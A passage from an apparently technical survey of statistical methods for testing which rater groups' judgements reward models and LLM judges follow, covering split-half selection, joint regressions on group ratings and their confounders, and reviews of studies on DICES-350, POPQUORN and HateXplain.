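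Jha calls 9.2% a floor, because the unanimous pairs are the easier ones. But it isn't a floor on how often the two populations really differ, because chance alone could produce a similar figure. If, ignoring ties, every rater, expert or not, had the same 82% chance of choosing the better-liked answer, the two panels of two would still pick opposite winners in about 9% of the pairs on which both were unanimous. Stronger evidence of a real difference would be experts disagreeing with crowdworkers more often than with other experts.

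A related comparison can separate lasting disagreement from momentary wavering. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that one anonymous forced choice per rater can't tell the two apart. If votes split 50–50, every rater may be tossing a coin, or half the raters may always prefer the first answer and half the second. Asking the same raters again distinguishes these cases. Two votes by one rater differ half the time in the first case and never in the second, while votes by two different raters differ half the time in both. In general,

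D_diff − D_same = τ/2,

where D_diff is the chance that two different raters disagree, D_same the chance that one rater disagrees with their own earlier vote, and τ the variance between raters in their average preference, with votes coded +1 and −1. The result assumes that the second vote is a fresh judgement, so a rater who remembers the first would make disagreement look more lasting than it is. Lasting differences between individuals also need not follow group lines.

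False disagreement usually pulls the siding rate towards 50%, because a model can match one panel's sampling errors only by luck. If one group has more raters, however, false disagreement can make the model appear to favour that group. In the earlier example of groups with identical views, suppose A has a panel of 25 and B a panel of five. When the panel majorities differ, A's is more likely to match the majority that both populations share. A model that always picks the answer 60% of people prefer would therefore side with A on 72% of these "contested" pairs.

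### Selecting with one half of the raters and scoring with the other

To keep chance disagreements from biasing the result, the researcher can choose the pairs with some raters and score the model against others. The researcher splits each group randomly in half and selects the pairs on which the first halves have opposite majorities. For each selected pair, the researcher calculates the share of each group's second half that prefers the model's choice. The model's lean towards A is the average share in A minus the average share in B. If a pair was selected only because of chance differences between the first halves, the expected shares in the second halves are equal, so the pair adds nothing to the lean on average. Using vote shares instead of majorities also removes the advantage of the larger panel.

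Suppose the first halves select 200 pairs. In 100 of them the groups really disagree, with 80% of A and 20% of B preferring A's favourite, and the model picks that favourite in 75. In the other 100 the panels disagree only by chance, and the model matches A's panel in about 50. Scoring with the first halves gives a siding rate of 125/200 = 62.5%, which is too low because the rate on the real disagreements is 75%.

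In the second halves, the model's choice on the real disputes has the support of 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65% of A's raters and 35% of B's. That is a lean of 30 points towards A, or 15 points over all 200 pairs, since the accidents add nothing. Also in the second halves, support for A's favourite is 60 points higher in A than in B on the real disputes and no higher on the accidents, so the average difference is 30 points. The lean is this difference multiplied by (2p − 1), just as the overall gap was d multiplied by (2p − 1). Here 2p − 1 = 15/30 = 0.5, so p = 0.75, the correct rate. Disputes on which the groups differ more count for more in this estimate.

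Halving the panels makes the selection noisier, and a single split may be unlucky, so the researcher should average over many random splits. DICES-350 has enough raters for this, although half of its smallest ethnic group is only six or seven people.

Even with a clean selection, the results apply only to the selected items. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) tried to replicate a pattern linking certain logical words to disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers had found the pattern among items chosen for low agreement, but it did not appear in an unselected set.

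A repeatable disagreement can also come from unclear instructions rather than different values. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares how three doctoral students and 13 language models classified texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed most about the texts that also divided the students, and clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among both the students and the models. If two groups read an unclear instruction differently, testing a model on the items they dispute may show whose reading it shares.

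### How decisively models score split votes

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined how reward models treat pairs of answers that divide raters. They used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the latter a dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that raters preferred different answers on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They read samples of these disputed pairs and attributed most of the disagreements to taste or vague prompts. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Outright errors contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

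They then trained reward models from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when no rater opposed the majority and by 1.22, only about a fifth less, when raters diverged. The average difference was 1.34 on pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite answers and 0.86 on pairs they agreed were tied.

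Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score difference predicts that raters will disagree. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen pair on which raters disagreed has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed. A perfect detector would reach 1, and random guessing would reach 0.5. The ordinary reward models, including two large public ones, reached only 0.40 to 0.49. Models that predict a spread of ratings instead of one score reached up to 0.65.

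The study's LLM judge, a language model that compares answers directly, was just as decisive on MultiPref. It named a winner on 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs with an agreed winner, but on only 42.6% of agreed ties, which suggests it could recognise when two answers were equally good but not when raters disagreed about them. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often on diverging pairs (57.3%) than on pairs with an agreed winner (64.6%).

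The labels used in training account for some of this decisiveness. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found that Bradley–Terry models trained on vote shares give smaller score differences than those trained on majority labels. But smaller differences overall do not help identify the disputed pairs. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every MultiPref vote instead of the majority label, the model became less confident on agreed and disputed pairs alike. The average probability it gave the response it preferred on agreed pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.67, and its ability to detect disputes did not improve, going from 0.46 to 0.44.

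*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and 25 ratings on each of 750 single answers. Scores from six reward models and four LLM judges correlated less well with the average human judgement on items where people disagreed more. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar pattern in a test of 150 pairs. One reward model's correlation with estimated public preference was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several, though those estimates came from three people guessing how ten others would choose.

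Some of the drop in correlation that *Artificial Hivemind* reports on disputed items follows from how correlation is calculated. When raters are evenly split between two answers, the average preference is close to zero, so the most disputed pairs differ little from one another in the human data. If the human averages and the model's errors both have a spread of 1, the correlation is 1/√(1² + 1²) = 0.71. If the spread of the human averages is halved and the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.5/√(0.5² + 1²) = 0.45. The lower correlations therefore don't establish that the models make larger errors on disputed items.

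### Which side models take

A model's decisiveness on a split vote does not show which group it agrees with. Jha tested this with three open language models as judges, using samples of 2,500 MultiPref pairs for which it was known which votes came from experts and which from crowdworkers. Overall, the judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. On pairs where the two majorities differed, the judge with the largest overall gap matched the crowdworkers 46.3% of the time, the experts 34.0% and neither 19.7%. Its gap on these pairs was therefore 12.3 points, compared with 6.9 overall.

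The same votes were used to select the items and to score the judges, so the judges could lean towards the crowd merely because its majority was less noisy than the experts'. Jha first suspected label noise, but withdrew that explanation because the steadier judges leaned less towards the crowd, not more. Three judges are too few to settle the question. The order of the answers also mattered more than the choice of raters, since swapping it reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs.

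In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied hate speech labels without information about the raters. They used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The first learned the majority label, the second learned the vote shares, and the third learned 106 raters' labels separately and averaged the resulting predictions. All three matched about 80% of the labels on posts where the raters agreed.

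On disputed posts, the classifiers matched the majority label 55–58% of the time and a minority label 29–31% of the time. Muhumuza and colleagues describe the other 70% or so of predictions as aligned with the majority, but this seems to include predictions that matched neither. Modelling each rater separately barely changed how often the classifiers matched a minority label, perhaps because averaging the predictions pooled the raters again.

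A match rate of 30% does not show whether the models follow a minority's judgements. If there are only two labels and a share q of all potential raters would choose label X, three raters split 2–1 for X with probability 3q²(1 − q) and 2–1 against it with probability 3q(1 − q)². X is therefore the minority label on a share 1 − q of split posts. If q is 0.7, a model that always predicts X, the label most potential raters would choose, will match the minority vote on 30% of split posts.

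Carelessness probably doesn't explain all the disagreements. Raters highlighted the words behind their decisions, and when one chose "hate speech" and another "offensive", their highlights usually overlapped substantially. They seem to have noticed the same words but disagreed about whether they amounted to hate speech. HateXplain contains no demographic data, so a minority vote can't be treated as the vote of a demographic minority, and a rater outvoted on one post may be in the majority on the next.

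### Rules that describe a group's safety judgements

DICES-350 records who its raters are, and Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used this information in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* to find out what groups disagree about. In their method, called annotator policy models, a language model first marks which concepts from a list, such as a false claim or a chatbot changing the subject, appear in each conversation. A simple model then learns rules that predict a group's majority verdict. It predicts that a conversation is unsafe if the conversation contains every concept in at least one rule. Comparing two groups' rules gives a readable account of where the groups differ.

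Millennials had a rule that older raters did not, against kind replies that change the subject after a user presents a falsehood as fact. The rule identified a conversation in which a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot talked warmly about nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials judged the conversation unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Another rule identified a conversation about tea for a cough, which college-educated raters judged unsafe and raters with a high-school education or less judged safe.

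To test such rules, Oesterling and colleagues take the conversations that group A calls unsafe and group B calls safe. The "unique rule contribution" is the fraction of these that trigger a rule found only in A's model and no rule found in both models. If 26 of 40 conversations do, it is 26/40 = 0.65. They also compared each group with the majority of all raters in this way. Most groups had rules that detected conversations the group called unsafe and the overall majority called safe. The rules detected fewer of these conversations for women, white raters, Generation Z and the college-educated, the largest groups in their categories.

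The measure does not penalise a rule that also applies where the two groups agree. A rule that marked every conversation as unsafe would score close to 1, though the fitting process discourages rules that broad. With only 350 conversations and few raters in each ethnic group, some rules may also describe chance patterns among the particular raters. Learning the rules from half of each group's raters and testing them on the other half would reveal such rules. Some disagreements had nothing to do with values, because certain raters marked conversations as unsafe for what the user said when their task was to judge the chatbot's reply.

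Annotator policy models describe the raters, not any reward model or assistant. To learn which group's judgements a reward model follows, a researcher still has to use it to score the disputed replies and safer alternatives, then check which score higher. The rules help by sorting the disputes by type. Without that sorting, a model that follows older raters on false claims and Millennials on medical advice could appear neutral.

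## Regression on several groups' ratings at once

An item counts as contested only if the two groups' majorities are on opposite sides, so tests on contested items ignore differences of degree. Suppose 90% of group A and 60% of group B prefer the first answer in one pair, while 60% of A and 90% of B prefer the first answer in another. Neither pair is contested, but a model that follows A should favour the first answer more strongly in the first pair. A regression can use such differences to measure tracking, because it predicts the model's score on every item from both groups' ratings together.

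### The equation for scores and for pairs

For item i, write Mᵢ for the model's score, Aᵢ and Bᵢ for the two group means, and Xᵢ for features of the answer such as its length, its tone and whether it is a refusal. The regression is

Mᵢ = α + β_A·Aᵢ + β_B·Bᵢ + γ·Xᵢ + εᵢ,

where α is a constant and εᵢ is the part of the score that the other terms fail to predict. The researcher chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared errors. β_A is A's conditional weight, the expected change in the model's score when A's mean rises by one unit and everything else in the equation stays the same. It measures what A's judgement adds once B's is known.

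The constant α accounts for any overall difference in strictness. If group A's raters scored every answer one point lower, α would change but β_A would not. The weights therefore depend on how each group rates answers relative to one another, and they don't show whether a model is as lenient as one of the groups.

With preference pairs, the outcome can be the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers, which also cancels the arbitrary offset between prompts. An LLM judge may only name a winner, and then the researcher needs the logistic version:

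P(model picks the first answer) = σ(α + β_A·aᵢ + β_B·bᵢ + γ·xᵢ).

In this version, aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of each group that prefer the first answer, minus 0.5, and xᵢ contains differences between the two answers' features, such as the first answer's length minus the second's. α measures any tendency of the model to pick whichever answer comes first. Suppose β_A = 4, β_B = 1, and α and γ are zero. If 80% of A and 40% of B prefer the first answer, the sum is 4 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.1, and the model picks that answer with probability 0.75. If A's share rises to 90% and B's stays at 40%, the probability rises to 0.82.

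### How overlap between the groups changes the weights

To compare weights, the researcher standardises all three variables, subtracting the mean of each and dividing by its standard deviation. Leave out the features for now, and write r_MA and r_MB for the model's correlations with the two groups and ρ for the correlation between the groups. Least squares then requires

r_MA = β_A + ρ·β_B and r_MB = β_B + ρ·β_A.

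The model's correlation with A thus has two parts, A's own weight and a share of B's weight that A picks up by resembling B. Solving the two equations gives

β_A = (r_MA − ρ·r_MB) / (1 − ρ²),

and the same formula with A and B exchanged gives β_B.

Suppose the model correlates at 0.60 with group A and 0.55 with group B, and the groups correlate at 0.80 with each other. Then β_A = (0.60 − 0.80 × 0.55) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.16 / 0.36 = 0.44, and β_B = (0.55 − 0.48) / 0.36 = 0.19. A's weight is more than twice B's, even though the model correlates almost equally with both groups. If the groups correlate at 0.95 with each other, the weights become 0.79 and −0.21.

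B's negative weight means that among items A rates equally, the model tends to give lower scores to those B rates higher. Across all items, the model's scores still rise with B's ratings, at a correlation of 0.55. B's weight turns negative whenever r_MB is less than ρ·r_MA, which in this example happens once the two groups' ratings correlate above 0.92.

Weights become unstable when groups nearly agree. If the correlation between two groups' ratings is ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the groups were uncorrelated and the errors equally large. The table shows this factor, called the variance inflation factor, for several values of ρ, with the approximate standard error of each weight for 350 items. The last column shows how the weights change if the model's correlation with B is 0.58 instead of 0.55.

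| Correlation between groups | Weights on A and B | Variance inflation | Standard error of each weight | Weights if r_MB is 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.43, 0.33 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.41, 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.44, 0.19 | 2.8 | 0.07 | 0.38, 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.55, 0.05 | 5.3 | 0.10 | 0.41, 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.79, −0.21 | 10.3 | 0.14 | 0.50, 0.10 |

A change of 0.03 in one correlation, well within sampling error for 350 items, moves both weights in the last row by about 0.3. The sum of the weights is much more stable. It equals (r_MA + r_MB)/(1 + ρ), which is 0.64 when the groups correlate at 0.80 and 0.59 when they correlate at 0.95. The gap between the weights equals (r_MA − r_MB)/(1 − ρ), which is 0.25 in the first case and 1.00 in the second. The data therefore give a precise estimate of how closely the model follows what the groups have in common, but only items where the groups' ratings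 differ provide evidence of which group it follows. When the groups correlate at 0.95, the difference between their standardised ratings has only a tenth of the variance of either group's ratings.

More items reduce the standard errors, but items on which the groups differ reduce them faster. A researcher who can still choose the items should include many of these, identifying them from the votes of raters who are not included in the regression. More raters per item also help, because noise in a group's mean rating usually shifts regression weight from that group to the other.

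### Whether to control for length, tone and refusal

Suppose A's raters like long answers more than B's do, and the model also gives long answers higher scores, for reasons unconnected with A. Without a control for length, A's weight will be positive. In an extreme case with only one group, length correlates at 0.6 with both the model's scores and A's ratings, and nothing else connects the two. The model's scores then correlate with A's ratings at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but adding length to the regression reduces A's weight to (0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6)/(1 − 0.36) = 0. A researcher who omitted length could wrongly conclude that the model generally follows A's judgement, when both merely favour long answers. This risk is realistic because Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common cause of disagreement between raters.

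Suppose instead that the model learned from A's training labels to favour long answers. Every correlation in the example could be the same, so the regression can't distinguish this case from the previous one, and controlling for length would again reduce A's weight to zero. Here the zero would be misleading, because A's view reached the model through the preference for long answers.

Groups do differ in how they respond to features of this kind. Oesterling and colleagues found a rule for Millennials that includes kindness and changes of subject, and a rule for college-educated raters that includes refusal. A regression that controls for these features would remove much of what set those groups apart. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* likewise traces disagreements between more than 100 crowd raters and safety experts partly to the structure and content of the conversations. Controlling for every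 feature that raters respond to would leave little except noise in either group's mean.

The weight without controls better measures overall tracking, because it includes every way the model's scores and A's ratings move together. The weight with controls measures only whether they still move together among answers of similar length and tone. Reporting both is more informative than reporting one. If A's weight falls from 0.44 to 0.10 when length is added as a control, length accounts for most of the tracking, and readers can decide whether a preference for long answers counts as the kind of judgement they care about.

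Some features make poor controls under either argument because they are themselves judgements. DICES-350, for example, includes an expert label for each conversation's degree of harm, from benign to extreme. Adding this label to the regression treats the experts as a third group, which may be useful but should be described that way. Oesterling and colleagues made a similar distinction in their list of concepts, recording whether a text mentions a weapon, for example, but leaving raters to judge whether the mention is harmful. Word count and refusal are also factual. Tone is harder to classify because groups differ in what they find polite, and a tone score from a language model or a few raters may already reflect one group's taste.

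Another problem with the logistic version is that its coefficients can grow when the researcher adds a control unrelated to either group, only because less variation remains. To compare results with and without controls, the researcher should calculate how much the predicted probability changes when A's share rises by, say, ten percentage points.

### A non-zero weight without any training labels

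A group can have a large weight even if it supplied no training labels. Pretraining can cause this, as it did with the over-60s in the first section's example.

An omitted group can have the same effect. Suppose a developer trains a model only on labels from group C, and the model's scores correlate at 0.6 with C's ratings. C's ratings correlate at 0.9 with A's and 0.7 with B's, A's and B's correlate at 0.8, and both are related to the model's scores only through C's. The model's scores then correlate at 0.54 with A's ratings and 0.42 with B's, and a regression on those two groups gives weights of 0.57 and −0.03. A appears to have nearly all the influence, though the developer used none of its labels. Adding C's mean rating to the regression would bring both weights to zero, but the researcher can add it only if they recruited raters from C.

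A model can also depend on a group's labels when that group's weight is near zero. Suppose only group A's training labels taught the model to avoid insults, but group B's raters dislike insults just as much. A's ratings then add nothing to the regression once B's are included, so it can't attribute the behaviour to A, even though removing A's labels could change the model.

### What researchers have published so far

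No published study seems to have fitted this regression to a reward model's scores, with each rater group's ratings as a predictor. The closest analyses compare a model with one group at a time.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined Perspective API, a widely used commercial system that scores the toxicity of text. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each of 571 social media posts. The study split the raters at the average score on a scale of racist beliefs and correlated Perspective's scores with each group's ratings. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high on the scale and at 0.17 with those of people low on it (p = 0.056). On posts in African American English, the correlation was 0.22 higher for women than for men and 0.08 higher for white raters than for Black raters,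 though only the gender gap was clearly significant.

These correlations aren't enough to calculate the joint weights, which also depend on how strongly the two halves' ratings correlate with each other. Assume that 0.29 and 0.17 are correlations with each half's average rating of a post. If the two averages correlated at 0.3, the weights would be 0.26 and 0.09, so Perspective would track both halves. If they correlated at 0.7, the weights would be 0.34 and −0.06, so it would track only the raters with more racist beliefs. The second finding would be considerably more serious, but the published figures are compatible with either.

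Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, compared safety ratings from five language models with those of 112 DICES-350 raters. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.61 with the average of all raters. The researchers then correlated GPT-4's ratings with the average of each of ten groups defined by race and gender, and repeated the calculation 5,000 times with the raters' demographic labels shuffled. All ten correlations were within the range that shuffling produced. For Latina women that range was 0.44 to 0.64, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference. The researchers concluded that the dataset was too small to determine whether GPT-4 agreed with some groups more than others.

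Separate tests can also hold a model to different standards for different groups. *AltRA-Test* replaces one rating in a panel of three with the model's and checks that agreement within the panel does not fall by more than a set margin. The model therefore has to meet a higher standard for a group whose members agree closely. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement within groups on DICES-350, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Latinx raters had the highest agreement of any ethnic group, at 0.215, compared with 0.145 for white and Asian raters. That may partly explain the models' failures with Latinx raters. A joint regression would instead estimate how much Latinx ratings help predict a model's scores once the other groups' ratings are known.

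Results from one-group-at-a-time comparisons also conflict. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) cites an earlier study that found language models closest to white people and women on POPQUORN, and another by Movva and colleagues that found no clear pattern on DICES. In its own tests on several datasets, models were closer to white raters than to Black raters. Differences in tasks and models may explain the conflict, but so may differences in how noisy each group's average is.

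*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) used a regression of the same form to test what distinguishes the questionnaire items most strongly tied to the main dimension along which language models' answers vary. It entered average human ratings of six qualities of the items together, including how much an item concerns inner life and how much it concerns observable behaviour. The behaviour ratings alone correlated with the outcome at −0.23. In the joint regression, their coefficient was no longer clearly different from zero, while inner life (0.23) and social desirability (−0.41) kept clear associations. Replacing the six qualities with several groups' ratings of one quality would give the analysis described here.

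### How the analysis would run on DICES-350

DICES-350 suits the regression because every rater judged every conversation. But its conversations have different prompts, and a reward model's scores include an arbitrary offset that varies by prompt. The researcher can remove the offset by scoring a few alternative replies to each conversation, such as a standard refusal and several answers from one assistant, and subtracting their average score from the score of the reply that people rated. The result depends partly on how good the alternatives are, so the researcher should repeat the analysis with a second set of alternatives.

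Each group's mean is the share of its raters who judged the reply safe. Aroyo and colleagues count a rater's verdict as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of the detailed questions, which range from direct harm to political endorsement. Two groups can therefore have the same mean for different reasons. The dataset also has separate verdicts for harmful content, unfair bias and policy violations, so the researcher can run the regression on each. About 6% of overall verdicts are "unsure". The researcher could count these as half safe, then check whether leaving them out changes the weights.

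The groups in one regression should not share raters. A regression can include the mean ratings of men and women, or of the five ethnic groups, but one that used the means of women and Latinx raters would count Latinas twice. Groups that share no raters may still differ in more than the attribute that defines them. Of the 25 white raters, 18 belong to Generation X or older, compared with 5 of the 21 Asian raters, so a weight on white raters' ratings may reflect age instead.

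Men and women are the largest pair of groups but probably the hardest to separate. Prabhakaran and colleagues put agreement between men and women at 0.175, about midway between the agreement among men (0.187) and among women (0.160), so people agree with the other gender about as much as with their own. When Movva and colleagues split all the raters randomly into halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.95. Men and women are groups of nearly that size, so their averages probably correlate about as strongly, and the last row of the earlier table is a realistic guide. If the two weights total about 0.59, they would have to be as uneven as 0.56 and 0.03 for the difference to be significant.

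Groups defined by both ethnicity and gender differ more. For example, agreement is 0.218 among white men but 0.073 among Asian women. However, each of these groups has only nine raters, so the means are much noisier.

A second regression, run alongside the first, can control for length, refusal and topic. A model may also follow one group on medical advice and another on politics. To allow for this, let Tᵢ be 1 for medical conversations and 0 otherwise. Adding Tᵢ and the interaction terms θ_A·Aᵢ·Tᵢ and θ_B·Bᵢ·Tᵢ gives each group a separate weight on medical conversations. If β_A = 0.2 and θ_A = 0.4, A's weight is 0.6 on medical conversations and 0.2 elsewhere. The small sample is again a difficulty, because medical topics make up about 7% of the dataset, or 25 conversations. If the groups correlate at 0.95 on them, each medical weight has a standard error of about 0.5. For racial topics,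 which make up nearly 22% of the dataset, the standard error would be about 0.3.

When one item supplies several rows of data, standard errors need to account for the correlation between those rows. Suppose the researcher pools four reward models' scores for 350 conversations, giving 1,400 rows. All four models may score the same odd reply unexpectedly low, so their errors on a conversation are related. If those errors correlate at 0.6, the 1,400 rows carry about as much information on the weights as 1,400/(1 + 3 × 0.6) = 500 independent rows. Item-clustered standard errors allow for this by treating all rows from one conversation as a single cluster. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), in which several language models scored the neutrality of articles about the same politicians, clustered errors by politician. Its regressions for each encyclopedia also had a separate constant for each language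 model, to absorb differences in how generously the models scored. With preference data, the cluster should be the prompt, since four replies to one prompt form six pairs that share replies.

Sap and colleagues seem to have treated each rating as independent, because their p-value of 0.056 implies a few hundred observations in each half, and there were only 113 anti-Black posts. With 113 observations per half, the same two correlations would give a p-value of about 0.35. Neither p-value is right, because ratings of the same post are correlated but not identical. Clustering by post would estimate how correlated they are.

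Clustered errors still treat the raters as fixed, but another 47 men and 57 women would have produced somewhat different means. Prabhakaran and colleagues' significance test, which shuffles the raters' demographic profiles while leaving each person's ratings intact, could be adapted to account for this. The researcher would label 47 randomly chosen raters "men" and the rest "women", recompute the two means, refit the regression and record the gap between the weights, then repeat this several thousand times. If the real gap is more extreme than 95% of the shuffled ones, gender probably matters. Because the shuffled groups keep their original sizes, the comparison also accounts for the larger group's advantage of a less noisy mean.

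## Regression on who the rater is, and what confounds it

Researchers have more often used the raters' attributes as predictors, instead of their groups' ratings. Each row is one rater's label for one item, and the outcome is whether the model gave the same label or how far its label was from the rater's. These studies test language models that rate texts directly, not reward models. Their findings differ on which groups the models resemble, and some researchers conclude that a rater's group hardly matters.

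### One row per label

Write Mᵢ for the model's rating of item i and yᵢⱼ for rater j's rating of the same item. The distance version of the regression is

|Mᵢ − yᵢⱼ| = α + δ·Gⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where Gⱼ is 1 if rater j belongs to the group of interest and 0 if they belong to the reference group. The terms uᵢ and vⱼ are random intercepts. They allow for some items being harder than others, and for some raters being further from the model than others for reasons unrelated to their group. The version for exact matches is

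P(Mᵢ = yᵢⱼ) = σ(α + δ·Gⱼ + …).

A positive δ means the model is further from the group in the distance version, but matches the group more often in the exact-match version.

The coefficient δ measures agreement, whereas the conditional weights of the previous section measure tracking. Suppose a model rates four items 2, 3, 4 and 5. Everyone in group A rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and everyone in group B rates them 3, 3, 4 and 4. The model's ratings differ from A's by one point on every item and from B's by half a point on average, so δ indicates closer agreement with B. But the model's rating is always A's rating plus one, so a regression on the two group means gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0.

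Disagreement within a group also affects δ. If half of a group rates an item 2 and the other half rates it 4, the model's average distance from them is at least one point, whatever rating it gives. If everyone in a group rates the item 3, the mean is the same, but a model that answers 3 is at distance zero. A positive δ may therefore mean only that the group's members disagree more with each other.

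### Two analyses of POPQUORN

In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) had nine language models rate POPQUORN's emails for politeness and its 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The regression's outcome was the distance between the model's rating of an item and a group's average rating of it. The regression had a random intercept for the item but none for the rater.

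On politeness, all nine models were further from Black raters than from white raters, by 0.07 to 0.27 points, and further from Asian raters by 0.11 to 0.21. The offensiveness results were less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. GPT-3.5 was 0.32 points further from Black raters, but Tulu2-7B was slightly closer to them, and two other models showed no significant gap. Five of the nine models were significantly closer to women than to men on politeness.

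Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, tested GPT-4o and Claude on the same dataset. They sampled three individual ratings per text and measured the models' distance from them. Their regression included age, gender, ethnicity, occupation and education together, with random intercepts for item and rater. The table shows their GPT-4o results alongside Sun and colleagues' GPT-4 results, with standard errors in parentheses.

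| Extra distance from the model, in points | GPT-4, from group averages (Sun and colleagues) | GPT-4o, from individual ratings (Schäfer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black vs white raters | 0.22 (0.03) | 0.22 (0.06) |
| Offensiveness, Asian vs white raters | 0.22 (0.04) | 0.09 (0.08) |
| Politeness, Black vs white raters | 0.11 (0.02) | 0.14 (0.05) |
| Politeness, Asian vs white raters | 0.17 (0.02) | −0.08 (0.07) |
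| Politeness, women vs men | −0.07 (0.01) | −0.05 (0.03) |

The gap for Black raters is similar in both columns, but the gap for Asian raters differs. The choice of outcome probably explains part of that difference. Asian raters covered only 708 of the 1,500 comments, usually with one or two ratings each, while a typical comment had six or seven ratings from white raters. Averages over fewer people are noisier, and noise increases the measured distance. Individual ratings don't have this problem, because each is one person's judgement whatever the size of the group. The two studies also used different models and controls, so the comparison is only suggestive.

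Sun and colleagues reported that models lean towards women and Schäfer and colleagues found no significant gender effect, but their estimates for politeness are almost equal. Although later papers cite them as contradicting each other on gender, the studies differ mainly in their standard errors. Sun and colleagues used more of the data, but they did not account for the similarity between ratings from the same person. Each participant rated 50 emails, so Sun and colleagues' standard error is probably too small.

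### Gaps that change direction between datasets

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, used exact matches between model and rater labels as the outcome. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts for four tasks, with three prompts each. Two tasks came from POPQUORN, and the other two concerned toxicity in social media posts and in Wikipedia comments. The models matched white raters more often than non-white raters on both POPQUORN tasks, but less often on the social media posts. They matched men less often on politeness and more often on the Wikipedia comments. Within a dataset, the three models usually matched the same groups more often.

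The gaps were small. Brown and colleagues report probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55, which appear to be coefficients passed through the logistic function σ, so 0.5 means no difference between groups. On that reading, 0.55 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.20, and a model that matched 60% of one group's labels would match about 65% of the other's. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups "is not a substantial concern".

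Their coding of ethnicity hides some of the variation, because it has only two categories, white and non-white. For example, in Schäfer and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on offensiveness, Black raters were 0.22 points further from the model than white raters and Asian raters 0.09 points further, while Hispanic raters and those of other ethnicities were 0.11 and 0.14 points closer. Weighted by the number of labels from each group, non-white raters were on average 0.11 points further away than white raters, half the gap for Black raters.

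In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues combined 219,359 labels from five datasets on offensive or hateful language. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open model Solar 10.7B. Before running any regression, they correlated each model's labels with each group's average labels. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini.

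| Dataset | Labels | Black raters | White raters | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 3,349 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| NLPositionality | 4,417 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 12,088 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 90,174 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 109,349 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

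Only the gap between Black and white raters had the same direction in all five datasets. The gender gap reversed in the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Hispanic raters were closer to GPT-4o mini than white raters were in that corpus, but further away in two other datasets.

Brown and colleagues took their social media posts from NLPositionality, which Alipour and colleagues also used, and both studies ran GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on it. Alipour and colleagues found both models closer to white raters than to any other ethnic group, whereas Brown and colleagues found that both matched non-white raters more often than white raters. The studies used different prompts, one about hate speech and the other about toxicity. Their raters also differed, with 62% white in Alipour and colleagues' figures and 28% in Brown and colleagues'.

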